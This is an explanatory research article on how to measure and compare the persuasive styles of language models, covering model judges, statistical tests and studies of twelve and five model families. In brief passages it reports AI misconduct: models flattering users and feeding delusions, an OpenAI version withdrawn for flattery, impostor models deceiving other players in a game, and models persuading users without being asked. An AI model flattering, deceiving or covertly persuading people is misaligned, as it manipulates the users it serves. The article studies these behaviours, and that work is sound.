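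Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a simpler scheme. They took human replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, and had GPT-5.1 record whether each of the three appeals was present in each reply. In the prompt, they defined the appeals, gave examples, noted that a reply could contain more than one, and instructed the model not to refuse because of a sensitive topic.

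GPT-5.1 labelled about 97 per cent of the replies as containing a rational appeal and about 42 per cent as containing an emotional one. Only 1 per cent relied on emotion alone. If chatbot answers are similar, recording only whether each appeal is present could still show differences in emotional appeals. It would be nearly useless for rational ones, because an answer with one statistic would get the same label as an answer with ten paragraphs of evidence.

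The two smoke-alarm messages from the beginning, one about a study of 2,000 house fires and the other about waking in smoke, show how far the methods can disagree. Take a toy dictionary with five thinking words (because, think, know, reason, imagine) and five emotion words (afraid, alarm, grief, hope, terrible). The last two rows of the table show how a careful rater would probably apply the 0-to-2 rubric:

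| Measure | Study of house fires | Waking in smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking words | 0 of 28 (0%) | 1 of 22 (4.5%) |
| Emotion words | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| Rational appeal, 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Emotional appeal, 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 |

The word count gets both messages backwards because it counts "alarm", the device, as a word for fear and "imagine" as a sign of reasoning. A real dictionary has many more words and would give different percentages, but none of its words for fear would appear in the second message. The Persuasion Index does better here because it counts "2,000" as statistical evidence and "imagine" as imagery, which belongs to one of its emotional dimensions.

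A judge that marks each appeal as present or absent might also disagree with the rubric. The first message mentions deaths, and the definition of pathos that Chen and colleagues used includes evoking fear, so the judge could reasonably mark both appeals as present. The message would then look as mixed as one that gave equal space to statistics and a frightening story.

### When a judge rates its own family

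A model judge may score its own writing, or writing by other models in its family, differently from other text. When asked to choose the better text, it may choose the one that most resembles its own writing. When labelling appeals, a judge that routinely opens its own responses with a sentence of sympathy might classify such a sentence as ordinary politeness instead of an emotional appeal.

Suppose two models each make emotional appeals in 40 per cent of their answers, but the judge belongs to the same family as one of them and misses a quarter of that model's appeals. The measured rates would be 30 per cent for that model and 40 per cent for the other. Collecting more answers would make this false difference look more certain.

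The effect of a scoring model's bias towards particular writers depends on the comparison. In Moore and colleagues' experiments with human participants, GPT-5 wrote all the messages, so GPT-5.1's scores could not be biased towards one writer over another, though they could still be too high or too low overall. When Pauli, Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare messages for men and women, each pair came from the same model, so a general bias towards OpenAI's models would largely cancel out, but it would not if GPT-4o compared GPT-5 with Claude.

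The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a developer whose models are not in the test. Chen and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 because it was not among the eight models they tested, but two of the eight, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5, also came from OpenAI. This overlap matters less in their study because people wrote the texts that GPT-5.1 labelled. Excluding only the judge would not be enough in a comparison of texts written by models.

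Researchers can also repeat the scoring with a second judge from another developer and check whether the models rank in the same order. Chen and colleagues had GLM-5.2 relabel all the replies, and its labels agreed with GPT-5.1's at a kappa of 0.82. But two judges can make the same mistake. On a different task, predicting whether a reply had changed the poster's mind, their eight models agreed with one another (0.19 to 0.55) more than with the posters (0.08 to 0.18).

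Human checks are the best protection against shared mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was 0.66. The judge, GPT-5.1, had an agreement of 0.57 with one of them and 0.74 with the other, so by this measure it did about as well as a second person. But these figures pool the three appeals, and nearly every reply contained a rational appeal. Agreement on emotional appeals alone could be much lower.

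A human check should also report results separately for each tested model. In the example above, the judge would be right about most texts, so a single agreement figure might look good. Only separate figures would show that the judge was missing emotional appeals in texts from one model family.

### Choosing a method for a claim

Word counts are enough for a claim about vocabulary, such as that one model uses fear words twice as often as another on the same prompts. They take little computation, and anyone with the same dictionary can repeat them. The Persuasion Index suits claims about visible features, such as numbers, named sources or references to deadlines. Its rules are also fixed, so researchers can score next year's models in the same way. If a developer updates or withdraws a model judge in the meantime, researchers would need to rescore the old texts with the new judge.

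Trained classifiers are most suitable for very large collections of text that resemble their training data. Ji and colleagues used theirs to track changes in US presidential debates between 1960 and 2020. For a few thousand chatbot answers, a general-purpose judge is usually simpler, and researchers can change its definitions without training anything.

A model judge from outside the tested families, with human coders checking a sample, is probably the best way to test whether one model makes more emotional appeals than another. At a minute per answer, three people could each code 150 answers from each of two models in about 15 hours combined. If the judge finds emotional appeals equally well for both models, its labels for the remaining answers are reasonable evidence. If it does worse on one model, the researchers should correct for that or use another judge.

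Most of these methods would give the message about 2,000 house fires full marks for rational appeal, although its figures are invented. To judge whether one model argues better than another, someone therefore has to examine the evidence and the reasoning.

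## Testing whether two models' profiles really differ

Once a judge has labelled the answers, researchers can tabulate how often each model uses each technique. Even two sets of answers from the same model will differ a little. Before claiming that two models have different styles, researchers need to show that the gap between them is larger than chance or the choice of questions would produce.

The examples below use three invented models. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that contain a technique, and one answer can contain several:

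| Technique | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 90% | 60% | 45% | 65% |
| Encouragement | 30% | 60% | 15% | 35% |
| Statistics | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% |

### Summarising the gap between two profiles

The simplest summary is each model's difference from the average, in percentage points. Model A is 25 points above average for logical appeals, and Model B is 25 points above average for encouragement. These figures depend on which other models are in the table. Without Model C, the average for logical appeals would be 75 per cent, and Model A's lead would shrink to 15 points even though its answers hadn't changed. The direct difference between two models is a safer basis for claims about them.

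Cosine similarity compares whole profiles. It multiplies the two models' rates for each technique, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of each profile:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 when two models use the techniques in the same proportions and 0 when they have no techniques in common. It is 0.90 for Models A and B. For Models A and C it is exactly 1, because Model C uses every technique half as often as Model A.

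Jensen-Shannon divergence also compares whole profiles, but it needs shares that add up to 1. Overlapping labels don't, so researchers must convert them first. Model A's rates add up to 150 per cent, which gives shares of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Model B's shares are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The formula compares each profile, P and Q, with the midpoint between them, M:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

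Here the midpoint is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The third technique adds nothing, because both models have the same share of it. The other two give:

- Model A: 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) = 0.158 − 0.117 = 0.041
- Model B: 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3) = −0.129 + 0.166 = 0.037

The average divergence is about 0.039 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. Models A and C have a divergence of 0 because converting rates to shares removes the difference in how much each model persuades.

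Some software reports the square root of the divergence instead. The *jensenshannon* function in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, does this and uses natural logarithms by default, so it would give 0.164 for Models A and B, or 0.198 with base 2. Poungpeth and colleagues report divergences of 0.15 to 0.22 between five models and human answers, but these figures are hard to interpret unless we know which version they used. If 0.15 were a square root, the divergence itself would be only about 0.02.

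A divergence also can't be negative, so chance differences between samples push it above zero even when the models are the same. Two samples of 20 labels from one unchanged model, with true shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), would diverge by about 0.04 bits on average, as much as Models A and B do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model to show how much of a difference is noise. For persuasion profiles, researchers could run every model twice and check that the divergence between models is clearly larger than that between two runs of one model.

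### Why repeats don't replace variety

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. If every answer were independent, it would be √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of answers. Poungpeth and colleagues found logical appeals in 69 per cent of chatbot turns and collected about 1,530 turns per model. For a model with that rate, this formula gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 71 per cent.

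That interval is too narrow, because the turns came from only 40 starting questions. Two answers about gluten will usually resemble each other more than an answer about gluten resembles one about marketing. The design effect measures how much this similarity inflates the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of turns per question, about 38, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If we assume ρ is 0.2, the design effect is about 8.5. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, which raises it to about 3.4 points and widens the interval to 62 to 76 per cent. The 1,530 turns then contain as much information as about 180 independent ones.

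Under the same assumption, adding more turns from those 40 questions could not bring the standard error below 3.3 points, but spreading the 1,530 turns over 400 questions would reduce it to 1.5 points.

The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10 per cent on another. Researchers therefore need to estimate the correlation from the answers they collect.

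One way to test the difference between two models is to resample whole questions. For a set of 40, a program draws 40 questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each one, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated differences gives a confidence interval. Kaplan used this method with questions that each had six paraphrases, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a version of it.

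Giving both models the same questions also helps, because researchers can then compare them question by question. Suppose each model's rate has a standard error of 3.4 points. Treating their answers as unrelated gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the difference, so an eight-point gap could be due to chance. If the models' rates have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of 3.4 points, and the eight-point gap would be statistically significant.

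Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. A model that makes an emotional appeal in 60 per cent of its answers to a question might make one every time at temperature zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the behaviour researchers want to measure and can increase the differences between questions.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider range of similar questions. Some pairs of models may differ reliably on the fixed set but not on the wider range. A claim about default style normally concerns the wider range, so it needs the larger standard error, which accounts for the choice of questions.

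### Separating family, model, topic and wording

A confidence interval can show that two models differ, but not whether the difference belongs to their families. For that, researchers can fit a mixed model, a statistical model that divides the variation among several sources at once:

score = average + family + model within family + topic + prompt wording + interactions + sampling noise

For a technique such as encouragement, each part has its own meaning:

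| Part | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|
| Family | Models from one family are alike and differ from other families |
| Model within family | Versions or sizes in the same family differ |
| Topic | All models encourage more on some subjects, such as mental health |
| Prompt wording | Rephrasing a request changes every model's answers in the same way |
| Interactions | The gap between models or families depends on the topic or wording |
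| Sampling noise | One model varies when it answers the same prompt again |

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses mixed models that can include language model families, prompts and groups of related questions. It also pools information, so a rate based on few answers moves towards the average of its group. This makes estimates from small samples less erratic, but it can hide a real difference between a language model and the rest of its family.

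When every model gets the same prompts, the topic and wording effects that all models share cancel out of a comparison, but effects that differ between models (interactions) remain. Model A might make more emotional appeals than Model B about health and fewer about tax, with equal averages. A new set of topics with more health questions would then make Model A look more emotional. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about 54 models on nine tests of AI agents, where interactions between model and test can change the rankings even if the average model effects stay the same.

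How much of the variation comes from the model, the prompt or sampling noise depends on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of model explained 41 per cent of the variation in originality, the prompt 36 per cent and sampling noise 11 per cent. For fluency, the quantity of output, the figures were 51, 4 and 34 per cent. Persuasive style could resemble either, so researchers should measure the effect of wording before deciding how many versions of a prompt to use.

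*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) offers a workable design. It repeated one wording ten times to estimate sampling noise, then tried 30 wordings at temperature zero to estimate sensitivity to the prompt. When a model gave fewer than two valid answers, for example because it refused, the study left the sampling noise undefined instead of recording it as zero, so that a model that always refused would not look perfectly consistent.

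Wording may also matter much more for some kinds of task than for others. *Brittlebench* (2026) reworded test questions without changing their meaning, and treats the share of variation it attributes to wording as an upper limit. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that prompt wording explained under 3 per cent of the variation on a multiple-choice test. Open requests for persuasion leave more room for wording to change the answer.

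When a model judge scores the texts, the mixed model should also include the judge. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge explained 44 per cent of the variation. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that differences between the texts explained only 34 per cent of the variation in scores on average, but 74 per cent for sentiment. Kaplan found that the tested models contributed more noise than the judge, which is compatible with these results because Kaplan compared versions of a model under the same judge, so any constant bias cancelled out.

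Messing also simulated comparisons that used one judge and one prompt wording. The confidence intervals should have contained the average result across several judges and wordings 95 per cent of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, they did so only 78 per cent of the time, because they had narrowed around that one judge's results.

### Why family effects are hard to estimate

Poungpeth and colleagues tested only one model from each of five developers, so their results can't show whether GPT-5's profile is typical of OpenAI's models or peculiar to GPT-5.

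Testing several models per family still leaves a lot of uncertainty if there are few families. Suppose four family averages have a standard deviation of five percentage points. If family averages follow a normal distribution, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 19 points. Collecting more answers per model would make each average more precise but would not increase the number of families.

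When a model family has few members, one unusual model can shift the family's average. With only two models, researchers can hardly tell whether the family has a distinctive style or one model is an outlier.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of automated marking, also had small numbers of groups, so it used a Bayesian model to stabilise its estimates. Such a model combines the data with prior assumptions about how large the effects are likely to be. With four families, the results may depend heavily on those assumptions, so researchers should report how the results change under different assumptions. They could also limit the claim to the families they tested, which avoids estimating how much families vary in general.

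### Controlling for length

A difference in length can look like a difference in style. Suppose two models each have a 20 per cent chance of making an encouraging remark in every 100 words. If the first writes 100-word answers and the second 400-word answers, the judge will find encouragement in 20 per cent of the first model's answers and 59 per cent of the second's.

Counting remarks per thousand words would remove that difference, but it can create another. If both models open every answer with one sentence of sympathy, the first model has ten such sentences per thousand words and the second has 2.5. Researchers can instead add answer length to the mixed model and estimate the difference between answers of equal length. This works only if the two models' answers overlap in length. If one model never writes fewer than 300 words and the other never writes more than 150, the comparison relies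 on guesses about answers that neither model wrote.

Limiting the number of labels also affects the comparison. Poungpeth and colleagues asked their judge for at most three prominent techniques per turn. This stops long answers from collecting dozens of labels, but if an answer adds a statistic to three other techniques, either the statistic or one of the others may go unrecorded.

A model may write more because it gives more evidence, so length can also be part of how it persuades. Adjusting for length then removes some of the difference that researchers want to find. The results should include both the unadjusted rates, which describe what users receive, and the adjusted rates, which show whether a model would still favour certain appeals in answers of the same length.

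### Correcting for many comparisons

Five models form ten pairs. Testing 40 techniques for each pair means 400 tests, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about 20 would be significant even if all five models were identical. A study that reports only the most striking gaps will probably include some of those false positives.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference 19 per cent of the time. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, this fell to 4 per cent. On real data from six models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction but only three afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed the corrected threshold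 when Mandujano Reyes used a mixed model instead.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest of 15 p-values with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It works well for a few claims chosen in advance, such as whether two models differ in their overall rates of rational and emotional appeals. For a first search through 40 techniques, the Benjamini-Hochberg method is more suitable. It is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences.

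Luettgau and colleagues argue that a single hierarchical model needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates all the differences together. Pooling does make extreme differences less common. But researchers still need a correction if they fit a separate statistical model for each of 40 techniques and report only the largest gaps.

### Models that change under the same name

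All of these methods assume that each model stays the same during the study. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but isn't publicly disclosed. The change could be new training, a different system prompt or a different safety filter. All nine developers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the developer's published evaluations.

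Such changes appear to be fairly common. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services hourly for over four months. They sent each one the letter "x", tracked the probabilities it gave for the first fragment of its reply, and found 37 likely changes. The method detects very small differences, including those caused by software or hardware changes, so many of the 37 may have had no visible effect on style.

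Some differences between test dates are much larger. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared how ChatGPT-5, tested through its API in August and October 2025, handled conversations that could feed a user's delusions. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery outweighed helpful ones such as pushback by roughly ten to one, while in October the helpful behaviours outweighed the harmful ones by about the same ratio. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in how the two teams ran the test may explain part of the reversal.

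Researchers should therefore test all the models over the same few days, in mixed order. They can also run the same set of prompts at the beginning and end of testing. If a model's profile changes more between those two runs than it did in the null test, its answers may come from two different versions, and researchers should analyse each version's answers separately.

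## Twelve models from four families asked to change someone's mind

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested two to four models from each of four developers, which allows comparisons within families as well as between them. They compared each model's default arguments with the ones it wrote in response to a request for rational or emotional arguments. Their paper appeared in February 2025, and newer models have since replaced all twelve:

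- OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o
- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- Meta: Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B
- Mistral AI: Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B

The researchers concluded that the models lean towards rational persuasion by default. The default answers contained few emotion words, but the word counts don't show that the answers were rational. The results also give only weak evidence that each family has its own style.

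### Three sets of answers

The rational and emotional answers came from an earlier study of how models adapt to a reader's personality, *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt gave the recipient's gender and a low, medium or high level of one personality trait. For example, a model might have to use emotional arguments about the death penalty to convince a woman with high neuroticism. The other questions were about gay marriage, abortion, illegal immigration and climate change. Two genders, five traits, three levels, five questions, two answers (yes and no) and two types of argument make 600 combinations, and each model received every combination once.

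For the 2025 study, the researchers added a default prompt that left out the gender, the personality and the type of argument. They ran each version of it 60 times per model. If they used all five questions with both answers, that also makes 600 responses per model.

The prompts were also ambiguous. The default prompt told the model that it wanted to convince an interlocutor "and answered" yes or no to the question. A model could take that answer as the one to defend or argue against. Each question came with both answers, so a model that always interpreted the prompt the same way would still have argued both sides equally often.

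### Why emotional prompts raised the cognition scores

The researchers scored all three sets with the word-counting program LIWC-22. As expected, the emotional prompts produced the most affect words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 11.02 per cent, and Mixtral 8x7B had 10.20 per cent. Words for particular emotions were much rarer. The highest rates of anxiety words were 0.46 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.44 per cent for GPT-4o, which is one or two words in a 350-word answer.

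The emotional prompts also raised most of the cognition scores, which the researchers had chosen as signs of rational persuasion. Words for insight, certainty, doubt and memory generally became more common, as did absolutes like "always" and "never". Insight words reached 6.16 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, 5.28 per cent for Mixtral 8x22B and 5.17 per cent for GPT-4o.

The researchers suggest that emotional prompts can make arguments more cognitively complex. A simpler explanation is that emotional writing often uses words about thinking to address the reader. In one emotional answer from the 2024 dataset, GPT-4o tells a supporter of the death penalty that it understands their view. It then asks them to imagine the pain of the families, consider the family of the condemned person and think about wrongful executions. Most of these words introduce an emotional appeal, as "imagine" does in the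 smoke-alarm message.

The same answer also gives reasons, including that DNA evidence has cleared people on death row and that nobody can reverse an execution. Both explanations could therefore be partly right, but the causal words support the simpler one. Causal words are the cognition category closest to giving reasons, and only the two Llama models used them most under the emotional prompts. The other ten models used them most under either the rational or the default prompts.

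### Does the default lean rational?

The best evidence for a rational default is that the default answers scored lowest for affect, emotion and positive tone, below even the answers to the rational prompts. They also generally had more causal words than the answers to the emotional prompts.

But the default answers also had the lowest cognition scores. If cognition words indicate rational persuasion, the default answers were the least rational of the three sets and the emotional answers were the most rational. A measure that ranks the answers that way can't show which kind of persuasion the default answers resemble.

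A default answer can be rational and still score low on both cognition and affect, because an argument built from exonerations, court costs and murder rates may contain few cognitive or emotional words. The researchers also describe the default as cautious and tentative, although default answers tended to contain the fewest tentative words.

In eight of the twelve models, anger words were most common in the default answers, which the researchers interpret as a subtle emotional tendency. But the 2024 study's example of a high anger score is a calm numbered list from GPT-4 Turbo in favour of the death penalty, which covers DNA testing, deterrence and the cost of life imprisonment, and recommends a non-confrontational tone. All three sets of prompts covered similar topics, so the topics alone can't explain why the default answers scored highest. A larger share of the words in those answers might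 have been about crime and punishment, and a smaller share addressed to the reader.

The default prompt also differed from the others in not describing the recipient. In the 2024 study, nine models used significantly more anxiety words for a highly neurotic reader than for one low in neuroticism, by 0.41 percentage points on average. That is nearly as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's whole anxiety score. But one prompt in 15 described a highly neurotic reader, so this effect would add only about 0.03 points to a model's average.

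Describing a particular person in the prompt may change an answer in other ways too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began one answer by explaining how it would appeal to a highly neurotic man, and GPT-4 Turbo gave advice on how to approach someone disagreeable. The default prompt described nobody, so it was less likely to lead to such answers. The rational and emotional prompts described the same people, so it is fairer to compare their answers with each other than to compare either set with the default.

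The results therefore support a narrower claim, that on these five topics the models used fewer emotion words by default than under either of the other prompts. To find out whether they made more rational than emotional appeals, someone would have to code the default answers for both.

### Cialdini's principles in 517 answers

Four judges with backgrounds in psychology, sociology and AI coded a random tenth of the rational and emotional answers, 517 in total. They coded only for Cialdini's six principles, and counted a principle as present if at least three of them found it. A tenth of the full 7,200 answers would have been 720, so more than a quarter of the answers were probably missing, most likely because of refusals.

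Social proof was the most common principle, followed by authority. The order may depend on the topic. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) looked for the same principles in 28 answers about changing religion, using only the passages that human raters had marked as influential:

| Principle | Political arguments (517) | Answers about faith (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 59% | 32% |
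| Authority | 45.6% | 61% |
| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% | 82% |
| Liking | 27.1% | 25% |
| Scarcity | 8.3% | 0% |
| Reciprocity | 1.9% | 0% |

The answers about faith often presented a new religion as a continuation of the person's existing values, or suggested a small first step such as attending a service. Both count as commitment and consistency. A political argument about the death penalty has less room for small steps and more for citing what other countries have done.

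In the political arguments, commitment, liking, social proof and scarcity were more common with emotional prompts. Most models relied on authority and social proof when asked for rational arguments. The percentages in the first column therefore depend on how many answers of each type were in the sample and don't describe any model's default style.

### Differences within each family

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large models of the Claude 3 generation. Under emotional prompts, Haiku had the highest overall cognition score of the twelve models and the most words expressing certainty (0.84 per cent), while Opus had the most insight words. Most models used more positive than negative words, but Sonnet did not. These differences don't follow model size. Haiku and Opus used causal words most by default, while Sonnet used them most under rational prompts.

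OpenAI's models differed between versions. When asked for emotional arguments, GPT-3.5 Turbo used only appeals to commitment and consistency, while GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o also used liking and social proof. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 stood out for absolute words (1.04 and 1.2 per cent), and GPT-4o for words about anxiety and sadness.

The two Llama models were more alike than the two Mixtral models. Both Llama models used commitment, liking and social proof when asked for emotional arguments, and mostly authority when asked for rational ones. For rational arguments, Mixtral 8x7B used authority most often, while the larger 8x22B used social proof most often.

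Some models resembled another developer's models more than those in their own family. Under emotional prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the same three principles as GPT-4 and the Llama models, while Claude 3 Haiku and Opus mainly combined commitment with scarcity. But the judges had only about 22 answers per model for each type of prompt, so an observed rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 21 points. Two models would have to differ by about 30 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

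The word counts are based on many more answers. The table shows how many models in each family had their highest score for a category under a particular prompt:

| Highest score | OpenAI (4) | Anthropic (4) | Meta (2) | Mistral (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, by default | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative tone, by default | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Causal words, by default | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Causal words, rational prompt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
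| Causal words, emotional prompt | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All four Claude models used negative words most under default prompts, but this may be chance rather than a family trait. Eight of the twelve models did the same, and if those eight were spread at random, they would include all four Claude models about one time in seven. The Llama result is less likely to be chance, since the two Llama models were the only ones that used causal words most under emotional prompts. Even so, the study covered 17 word categories, so a few such coincidences are to be expected.

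The 2024 study, which covered 19 models from five families, provides stronger evidence for a Claude style. Anthropic's models used the most negative-emotion and conflict words. However, Anthropic's and Meta's models refused many of the requests, and all 19 models together completed only 9,171 of the 11,400 tasks. If Claude models were more willing to argue about the death penalty than about gay marriage, their remaining answers would contain more about crime, and the family difference could come partly from the topics they agreed to discuss.

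The researchers also name their models inconsistently. They list Llama 3 8B but report results for Llama 3.1 8B, a later model, so differences between the two Llamas may reflect version as well as size. They include OpenAI's o1 in one family result but don't list it among the models tested. They say "Claude Sonet", apparently Claude 3 Sonnet, produced no emotional answers for the judges to code, yet they describe the tone of Claude 3 Sonnet's emotional answers. Perhaps the model wrote a few that weren't in the random sample.

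### Persuasion in a game and a simulated election

*Among Them* (Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues, 2025) made a more balanced comparison of model size, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The models played 640 rounds of a text game based on *Among Us*. In each round, four crewmates tried to complete tasks and identify an impostor, who tried to eliminate them. When somebody found a body, the players discussed what they had seen and voted on whom to remove.

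The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash label the discussions using a list of 25 techniques, none of which the prompts had suggested. It found 22 of them, all except humour, sarcasm and self-deprecation. The most common were appeals to logic and shifting the burden of proof, which means demanding that others prove their innocence. The labels agreed only moderately with human labels, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

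Small and large models used almost the same number of persuasive phrases in total. The larger model could still have used more in one family and fewer in another, since those differences would cancel out in the totals. Size didn't predict who won either. Claude 3.5 Haiku won the most games, 100 out of 150, and GPT-4o won the fewest, with 60.

The Claude models used about 20 per cent more persuasive phrases than the other families. This comparison uses raw counts, and some models wrote far more than others. Llama 3.1 8B produced 12.8 million tokens over the tournament and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2.2 million, though these totals may include planning as well as discussion.

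A model's role also affected its style. Crewmates appealed to logic and credibility much more often than impostors, who made more use of distraction, deception and accusing others of what they had done themselves. An impostor can't give an honest account of its movements, so the game partly measures how models argue when the facts are against them. Impostors gave themselves away in 31 games, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the impostor in 23 of them. One impostor began its message by saying it would craft a response "as Dave the impostor".

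*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) looked for the same 25 techniques in a simulated election, where models played candidates and voters on a social network. The eight models included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Credibility, emotion and logic were the most common appeals, so emotional appeals were more prominent than in the game. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the models with the fewest persuasion labels, and had the fewest of all as a candidate. Bao warns that these totals mainly reflect how often each model posted. Claude's high count in the game therefore doesn't show that it generally tries to persuade more.

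### Size, version and post-training

A difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o could come from size, training data, post-training or all three, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about either model to separate these causes. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3 Sonnet has the same problem. Comparing models of different sizes within one generation is more informative, but developers may still train them differently.

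Research on general writing style suggests that size matters less than the developer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which model had written a text:

| Models to tell apart | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models from different developers | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Four post-trained models from different developers | 96.3% | 25% |
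| The base versions of those four models | 87.3% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before and after post-training | 96.8% | 50% |

The four base models were already easy to tell apart before any post-training, so some of the differences between developers come from pretraining. Post-training also seems to change style a great deal. But in the main experiments, the base models continued web text while the post-trained models answered chat prompts. If the Qwen comparison used the same setup, the difference in prompts would have made the base and post-trained versions easier to tell apart.

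Two other studies found habits that families share. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), a detector trained on one model's writing worked nearly as well on other models from the same family, even on a new kind of text, but often much worse on models from other families. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a classifier identified a text's family 80.4 per cent of the time and the exact model 49.6 per cent of the time, although there were fewer families than models to choose from. These classifiers can rely on favourite phrases or subjects, so two models could be easy to tell apart and still make the same number of emotional appeals.

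Post-training can also change a model's manner from one version to the next. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from OpenAI. The company withdrew a version of a ChatGPT model that flattered users too much, and it traced some models' constant mentions of goblins to faulty personality training. Such changes could make two versions of a model differ more than two sizes of the same model do.

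Newer comparisons within families mostly measure how persuasive models are, not their style. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) compared larger and smaller Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that tried to persuade other models. The larger ones were more persuasive overall, but their advantage disappeared in groups of mixed models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* included newer pairs such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, but tested each version's effect on people in a separate experiment.

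Llama and Mixtral are the best models for separating these explanations, because Meta and Mistral have released base and post-trained versions in more than one size. Researchers could give every version the same opening lines of an argument to continue, then count the rational and emotional appeals. A difference between the two sizes before post-training would suggest that size or pretraining is the cause, while a difference that appeared only afterwards would suggest post-training.

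## Five models in ordinary advice conversations

The twelve models in the previous comparison were all asked to change someone's mind. Most people who consult a chatbot instead want advice, such as why they put off going to bed or whether a marketing tool is safe to use. Poungpeth and colleagues call any unrequested persuasion in the answers "spontaneous persuasion". In April 2026 they published an audit of it in Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3, which have all since been replaced by newer models.

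All five models relied mainly on logical appeals. Four each used some techniques noticeably more than average, but the subject of the conversation made a bigger difference than the model.

### How the audit worked

The researchers took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. The questions included whether using a tool called PromoSM could get a YouTube channel suspended and whether Jared Kushner had abandoned a national COVID-19 testing plan for political advantage.

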